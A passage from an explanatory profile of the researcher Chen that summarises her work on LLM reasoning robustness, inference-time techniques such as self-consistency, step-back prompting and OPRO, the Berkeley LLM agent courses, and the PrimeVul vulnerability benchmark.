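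Results were less clear on very hard multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20%. It changed well over half of its right answers to wrong ones, and its score rose only because it corrected an even larger number of wrong answers. This looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with a vote among the same number of answers, the comparison that had overturned the case for debate. Their results are good evidence that the blanket claim of 2023 no longer holds, but they don't show that revision is the best use of the extra computation.

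### Irrelevant sentences and jumbled facts

Chen also worked on a series of tests of whether models can still solve a problem after it is altered. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school maths problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Claire is 18 and Jessica is 24. The added sentence is about how old Claire's father was twenty years ago.

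The researchers took 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, generated 58,052 variants and tested 4,000. With chain-of-thought prompting, Codex solved 95% of the originals but 72.4% of the variants. Even the best basic prompt solved every tested variant for only 18 of the 100 problems. Solving every variant is a strict test because each problem had about 40 tested variants. A model with an independent 2% chance of failing each variant would get all 40 right less than half the time.

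Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy on the variants to 77.8%, and a vote among 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. The test is somewhat artificial, because real documents rarely contain random sentences like the one about someone's shoe size in one of its templates. But the same instruction also improved answers about ordinary football reports by one to three points.

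Reasoning training has reduced this weakness without removing it. *DAGGER* (2026) tested maths problems in Bangla and found that distracting sentences lowered scores by up to 40.7 points for standard models and by 14 to 20 points for reasoning models, which wrote about five times as much text. These were mostly small open models, but stronger models can have the same problem even when their overall accuracy is stable. When *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) added distractors for GPT-5-mini, 14.8% of answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so average accuracy barely changed. Some of this switching may be ordinary variation between runs.

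Models also reasoned less accurately when the order of the facts changed. The statements "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A is true" imply that C is true, whatever order they come in. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, generated 27,000 puzzles of this kind and counted an answer as correct only if the whole proof was valid. On puzzles needing 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo succeeded 96.5% of the time when the rules appeared in the order of the proof, and 76% to 84.5% of the time in other orders. GPT-3.5 fell from 30% to 2% or less. The models tended to use the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule depended on a fact not yet proved, they often made that fact up.

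The team also reordered the sentences in 220 school maths problems. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, spends half of the remaining bills after he gets home, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The fact that he lost 10 bills on the way home comes last. Subtracting the lost bills first gives the correct answer of 240 bills, but a model subtracted 10 at the end and got 290. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% on the reordered problems.

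A person could easily make the same mistake with Thomas's money. The researchers also used a program to look for orderings that made a model fail, so the maths results probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary change in order. The logic puzzles are better evidence because their orderings did not depend on how the models performed.

By 2026, the order of premises alone had become a minor problem for the strongest models, but they were still sensitive to wording. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the premises without changing the answer, including using converse phrasing such as "B is behind A" for "A is in front of B", lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11.2 for GPT-5.

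### Longer sums and fuller diaries

Length generalization is the ability to solve problems longer than those seen in training, as a child who has learned to add three-digit numbers can usually add ten-digit ones. Neural networks are often bad at it. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, from scratch on sums of up to 40 digits and tested them on longer ones.

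The researchers had to make the task easier to learn. They wrote 42 + 39 = 81 as a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, so that matching letters marked digits in the same column. They also reversed the digits, so that the network would start with the units, as people do on paper. Finally, they changed how the network represents position. The best of ten networks then scored above 98% on 100-digit sums.

The other nine varied widely, although all ten had the same design and training data, differed only in their random starting values, and were perfect on sums of up to 40 digits. Normal tests would not have revealed which network had learned a method that works at any length. These networks had only 25 million parameters and did nothing but add, so the result is little evidence of how well a commercial model does arithmetic, especially one with a calculator. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026)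 still describes it as unclear why success varies from problem to problem.

Planning problems also get harder as they grow. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), which Chen co-authored, tested models on 1,600 problems about planning trips, 1,000 about planning a day of meeting friends and 1,000 about scheduling with calendars. One problem is to plan a 14-day trip with seven days in Reykjavik, four in London and five in Bucharest, where the traveller must meet a friend between days 10 and 14. Direct flights connect only Reykjavik with London and London with Bucharest. Since a day of travel counts for both cities, the answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

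The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved 34.8% of the trip-planning problems, and every model scored below 5% on trips with ten cities. The best scores were 47% for meetings and 48.9% for calendars. Asking the models to check and correct their trip plans lowered their scores, with larger drops for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro than for GPT-3.5. Worked examples helped more, raising Gemini's trip score from 2.7% with one example to 39.9% with 800.

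The benchmark used real flights and driving times, but a program generated the tasks, and each trip had only one acceptable plan, which left less freedom than actual travellers have. A conventional search program could also solve these problems. Chen later co-wrote a paper that addressed them with Mind Evolution, a search method for language models. The benchmark gave models all the necessary information but no tools, so it measures planning in text alone, which is only part of what a full agent can do.

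### When the old method no longer works

Most of these tests keep the solution the same and change the presentation. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which Chen also co-wrote, changes the solution. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, changing as little as they could. They wrote two variants of each problem, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one that it doesn't.

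In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a chosen order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Only 20 of the 720 ordered choices meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the variant right in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

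All 18 models, including early reasoning models, did worse on the hard variants. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple variants and 78.5% on the hard ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 92.5%, 91.0% and 78.1%. The similar scores on the originals and simple variants suggest that these two models had not just memorised the answers.

The drop on the hard variants is harder to interpret. The students made those problems more difficult as well as different, as *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also points out, so a drop would be unsurprising even for a model that never relied on memory. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues examined 20 of o1-mini's mistakes on hard variants of problems it could otherwise solve. They attributed 40% to the use of a remembered method where it no longer applied, compared with 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These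 are rough estimates from small samples, but they suggest that misapplied methods caused a sizable minority of the mistakes.

Newer models have been tested more on changes to the text than on changes to the mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 such text changes to problems from AIME, an American competition for school students. The leading models mostly handled them, except Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Because the underlying problems stayed the same, a model could pass this test and still use the wrong method when a small edit changes what the problem requires.

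## Teaching LLM agents, and Chen's public views on their security and reliability

Chen taught much of this research to a wider audience through two open Berkeley courses on LLM agents, which she ran with Dawn Song in autumn 2024 and spring 2025. Berkeley students took the courses for credit, and anyone else could follow them online. Her lecture in the second course is the fullest public account of how she thinks people should get reliable answers from a language model. She has said much less in public about the security of agents.

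### The two courses

The 2024 course, Large Language Model Agents, covered topics from the basics of reasoning and planning to uses such as code generation, robotics and medicine. ACTION, a US research institute for AI and cyber security in which Song is a lead researcher, published the course description before teaching began. According to the description, the course would discuss the "limitations and potential risks of current LLM agents", and one of the eleven listed topics was privacy, safety and ethics. One participant wrote in *LLM Agents MOOC* (2024) that the course had twelve lectures with a quiz each, three labs, a written article and a hackathon, and that it focused more on research papers than a comparable series for practitioners did.

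Chen gave none of those twelve lectures, but two of her regular co-authors spoke. Denny Zhou opened the course with a lecture on reasoning, and Yuandong Tian spoke about combining neural and symbolic decision making. The course ended with lectures on safety. Ben Mann of Anthropic lectured on measuring what agents can do and on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to how capable its models are. Song gave the last lecture, on trustworthy agents and on basing AI policy on scientific evidence.

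The 2025 course, Advanced Large Language Model Agents, was narrower, and three of its twelve lectures were about mathematics and formal proof. Chen gave the first lecture. Charles Sutton, who had worked with her on SpreadsheetCoder, covered coding agents and detecting security flaws, and Song again gave the last lecture, on safe and secure agents. According to a student's summary, *Berkeley Rdi Agents Mooc Overview*, Song recommended several layers of defence. Co-teaching the course is weak evidence that Chen agrees with everything its lecturers said.

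Berkeley RDI, the university centre behind the courses, has published figures only for the series as a whole. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2025) put the community at over 25,000 learners in September 2025, and Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) put it at about 40,000 the following February. Both figures date from after Chen's two courses had ended, and the earlier one came as a third course was starting, so neither shows how many people took hers. Chen did not lecture in the third course, and there is no sign that she helped run it.

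### Three places to spend computation

Chen's lecture of 27 January 2025, "Inference-Time Techniques for LLM Reasoning", was about ways to get better answers from a trained model without retraining it, by changing how people prompt it, sample from it or search among its answers. A student's notes, *Lecture 01*, record the lecture in detail, though more in the student's words than hers.

She began with the reasoning models that had appeared since September 2024, such as OpenAI's o1. She said these models are all made, by various methods, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. This takes more computation than answering immediately, and she grouped the lecture's techniques by where they use the extra computation.

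One approach is to have the model write a single, longer answer. Ordinary examples in a prompt show the model what a final answer looks like but not how to reach it. Examples that include the reasoning, or just the sentence "Let's think step by step", make the model write out its steps, and it writes more steps for harder problems.

The model can also use the computation to generate many answers to the same question. The self-consistency method takes a vote among them, which helps only if the answers differ, so the sampling needs enough randomness. Chen told the students that a strong verifier, meaning a model trained to score answers, does better than a vote. Verifiers that score every step also gain more from extra samples than those that score only the final result. If a verifier can judge unfinished work, a search can abandon a bad line of reasoning early and continue with a more promising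 one.

Finally, the model can use the computation to revise an answer it already has. Chen presented mixed results from her own research on this. Self-Debug improved code by running it, but revision without outside feedback made reasoning worse, and debate between copies of a model did no better than a vote.

Chen said that the best way to divide a fixed budget between fresh answers and revisions depends on the task and the model, especially on how well the model can find its own mistakes, so developers have to test it. One student took away the rule of thumb that revision suits easy problems and harder ones need a mixture of both (*Berkeley Rdi Agents Mooc Overview*). Chen also said that good practice changes as models become more capable. This applies to her own papers too, since she and her co-authors tested most of the methods below on GPT-4, PaLM 2 (a Google model from 2023) and similar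 systems.

### Methods that need no checker

All seven methods here are joint work, and some were not part of the lecture. The main difference among them is that three need a reliable way to tell a good answer from a bad one and four do not.

*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced analogical prompting, in which the model invents its own worked examples so that people don't have to write them. The user prompts the model to recall a few relevant problems and solve them before solving the real one. In one case, three steak meals and three fish meals are given at random to a crew of six, and the model has to find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 made up and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls and marbles from a container, then correctly calculated 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

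The method raised accuracy by 4% on average across several models and types of task, and it worked better than giving the models examples written by people. The researchers had to tell the model to make its problems distinct, because some models kept producing the same one. On programming problems, models tended to copy their examples too closely, so the researchers had them write a short tutorial on the main ideas first. With smaller models, fetching real examples from a collection worked better, presumably because these models write worse examples.

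The method doesn't check whether the invented solutions are right. Its name also implies that the model benefits from the likeness between the old problem and the new one. *Relevant or Random* (2024) tested that idea and found that unrelated examples could sometimes help just as much, and that the correctness of the examples mattered more than their relevance. If so, the comparison with human analogy explains little of why the prompt works.

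Step-back prompting has the model answer a more general question before the specific one. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a gas whose temperature doubles while its volume grows eightfold. The model first names the relevant principle, the ideal gas law, under which pressure is proportional to temperature divided by volume. The new pressure is then 2/8, or a quarter, of the old one. For a question about which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954, the model first asks about her education history, which is much easier to look up.

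The table shows PaLM 2's accuracy, in per cent, on school physics questions and on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. "Retrieval" means the model also received a passage found by a search.

| Method | School physics | TimeQA, easier | TimeQA, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 66.4 | 42.6 | 40.4 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 65.0 | 41.8 | 39.8 |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" | 65.7 | 42.6 | 39.1 |
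| Retrieval | not tested | 67.8 | 46.8 |
| Step-back | 73.2 | 70.4 | 61.6 |
| Step-back and retrieval | not tested | 75.2 | 62.3 |

Adding step-back prompting to retrieval raised accuracy by 15.5 points on the harder TimeQA questions and by 7.4 points on the easier ones. The researchers suspect that broad facts, such as someone's full education history, are easier to find than narrow details. The physics result depends more on the model. GPT-4 scored 84.5% with step-back prompting and 82.9% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. In chemistry, the difference was only 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs.

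Zheng and colleagues also classified the remaining physics mistakes. More than 90% came after the model had identified the relevant principle, mostly in the reasoning or the arithmetic. The method fixed some old mistakes (20.5%) but also introduced new ones (11.9%).

*Self-Discover* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024) lets the model choose its own plan for a task. The model is given a list of general strategies, such as critical thinking or working step by step. It picks some and assembles them into a structure for the task, which it then fills in for each problem. In the best cases, the method raised accuracy by 32% over chain-of-thought prompting and beat self-consistency by more than 20% with a tenth to a fortieth of the computation.

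Universal Self-Consistency extends voting to answers that a program can't count. Ordinary self-consistency works for numerical answers because correct solutions end in the same number, but two good summaries of an article will rarely match word for word. Chen and her co-authors showed the model all its answers and asked it to pick the one most consistent with the rest. In *Lecture 01*, she reasons that a model finds it hard to judge whether an answer is correct, but that agreement should be easier to see. The method did as well as an ordinary vote on maths problems, and on code it matched a vote based on running the programs, without running them. As with any vote, a mistake the model makes most of the time will win.

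### Methods that need one

Chen co-led *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), which introduced a method called OPRO. The user describes a problem in words and gives the model a list of earlier solutions with their scores. The model proposes new solutions, a program scores them, and the best join the list for the next round. When the solutions are prompts, each prompt's score is the share of test questions a model answers correctly with it, so the method needs questions with known answers.

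The best-known prompt found with OPRO is the sentence about taking a deep breath. With it, a version of PaLM 2 scored 80.2% on the school maths problems of GSM8K, compared with 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". On physics and TimeQA, as the table above shows, the sentence did no better than asking the question with no instruction. It was a good prompt for one kind of problem, and there was little reason to expect it to work well in general.

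The method also needs a capable model to make the proposals. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tested it for 100 rounds with three sizes of Llama 2 and with Gemini Pro, and found that it did little for the smaller models. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) separates two reasons why such methods fail on numerical problems: the model may misunderstand the structure of the problem, or it may understand the structure but make errors in carrying out the steps. A better description of the problem might help with misunderstanding, but ordinary software seems better suited to carrying out the steps.

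In another 2023 paper, Tianle Cai, Chen and colleagues used language models as tool makers. A strong, expensive model is given a few examples of a recurring task, writes a small Python function that solves it, and tests the function on further examples. A cheaper model then uses the function on every new case. With GPT-4 making the tools and GPT-3.5 using them, the results were about as good as when GPT-4 did both jobs, at a much lower cost. Only a handful of examples check the function, so it can pass and still fail on an unusual case, and it will repeat that mistake whenever such a case comes up.

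Mind Evolution, which Kuang-Huei Lee, Chen and colleagues published in January 2025, depends the most on its checker. The model writes a set of candidate plans, and the checker, a program, scores each one and lists the conditions it breaks. The model then combines and revises the better plans, and the cycle repeats. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the method solved more than 98% of the problems in two planning benchmarks. In one of them, NATURAL PLAN, the same model had solved only about a third of the trip-planning problems on its own.

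Much of that difference must come from the checking program, which encodes every rule of the task and reports to the model which ones a plan has broken. Such a program is easy to write for flights and meeting times, but much harder to write for judging whether a holiday is pleasant or a legal argument is sound. A search this persistent will also tend to find bad plans that the checker fails to rule out. The result fits Chen's earlier findings on feedback well.

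### What Chen has said herself

Most of Chen's quotable remarks date from 2021, when she was still a doctoral student. In an interview that July for Meta Research's *Facebook Fellow Spotlight* (2021), she named "enhancing the security and trustworthiness of ML models" as one of the two "grand challenges" her research addressed. Speaking about her work on program synthesis, she said with a laugh that she was "not creating AI that will take people's jobs". She added, "Machines still have a long way to go", and said that progress came step by step. This seems to have been a comment on her work at the time rather than a forecast. The following year she co-authored the AlphaCode paper.

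In her 2021 research statement, Chen argued that large-scale training did not automatically take models "beyond text pattern matching", and she favoured adding a symbolic module. By January 2025 her emphasis had changed. The notes on her lecture end with two quotations from *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argues that general methods which "continue to scale with increased computation" win in the long run, and that building human discoveries into a system only gets in the way. A stack machine designed for nested commands, like the one Chen helped to build in 2020, is the kind of system he warns against. Still, quoting Sutton on a closing slide does not fully retract her earlier view. She had claimed that reasoning does not come automatically from scale, and the reasoning models she praised in the lecture had needed extra training and long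 chains of thought.

In her undated Google profile, Chen wrote that she wanted to see more use of deep learning in "challenging and security-critical applications", which suggests that she sees security research partly as a way to make more uses possible.

Two of her talks have titles close to the subject of this section. In April 2023 she gave "Adversarial Learning Meets Large Language Models" at a seminar of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It is her only listed talk whose title connects language models with her early work on attacks. Between November 2023 and June 2024 she gave "Self-Improvement with Large Language Models" five times, including at a workshop on agents at Carnegie Mellon University. There is little record of what she said in either talk. The Berkeley lecture, which covers self-improvement at length, is probably a fair guide to the later talk, but there is no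 similar guide to the earlier one.

### Finding security flaws, and the workshops

Chen kept working on security after her doctorate, though more on finding flaws in code than on attacking models. In 2025, she and eight co-authors, led by Yangruibo Ding, published a study at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. It introduced PrimeVul, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a piece of code contains a security flaw. Earlier benchmarks had made language models look good at this task.

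Ding, Chen and colleagues found serious problems in those benchmarks. Their makers had often collected code from security fixes and labelled every function that a fix touched as flawed, even if the programmer had only tidied it up. Some code also appeared in both the training and test data, so a model could score well by recalling it. For PrimeVul, the team cleaned up the labels, removed the duplicates, and tested models on newer code than they had trained on.

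A model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 score of 68.26% on an older benchmark, BigVul, but only 3.09% on PrimeVul. F1 combines how many flaws a model finds with how often its warnings are right. In the hardest test, which required telling a flawed function from its repaired version, GPT-4 did little better than guessing. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can find. The finding that a benchmark can overstate a model's ability is less dated. It resembles the finding in Chen's self-correction paper that much of the reported success had come from an answer key.

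Chen's interest in security shows more steadily in the workshops she has organised than in her papers. From 2022 to 2024 she co-chaired AISec, a workshop on AI and security at CCS, one of the main computer security conferences. She also helped to organise workshops on adversarial machine learning at CVPR, a computer vision conference, every year from 2020 to 2024, and one on the security and safety of machine learning at ICLR 2021. In 2024 she co-organised ICLR's workshop on LLM agents, a few months before the first Berkeley course. She spoke at the 2022 workshop on Deep Learning for Code, but there is no record that she organised it.

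Chen has no known public statements on catastrophic risk from AI, regulation or pausing AI development. Song's lectures covered policy, but they are not evidence of Chen's views on it.
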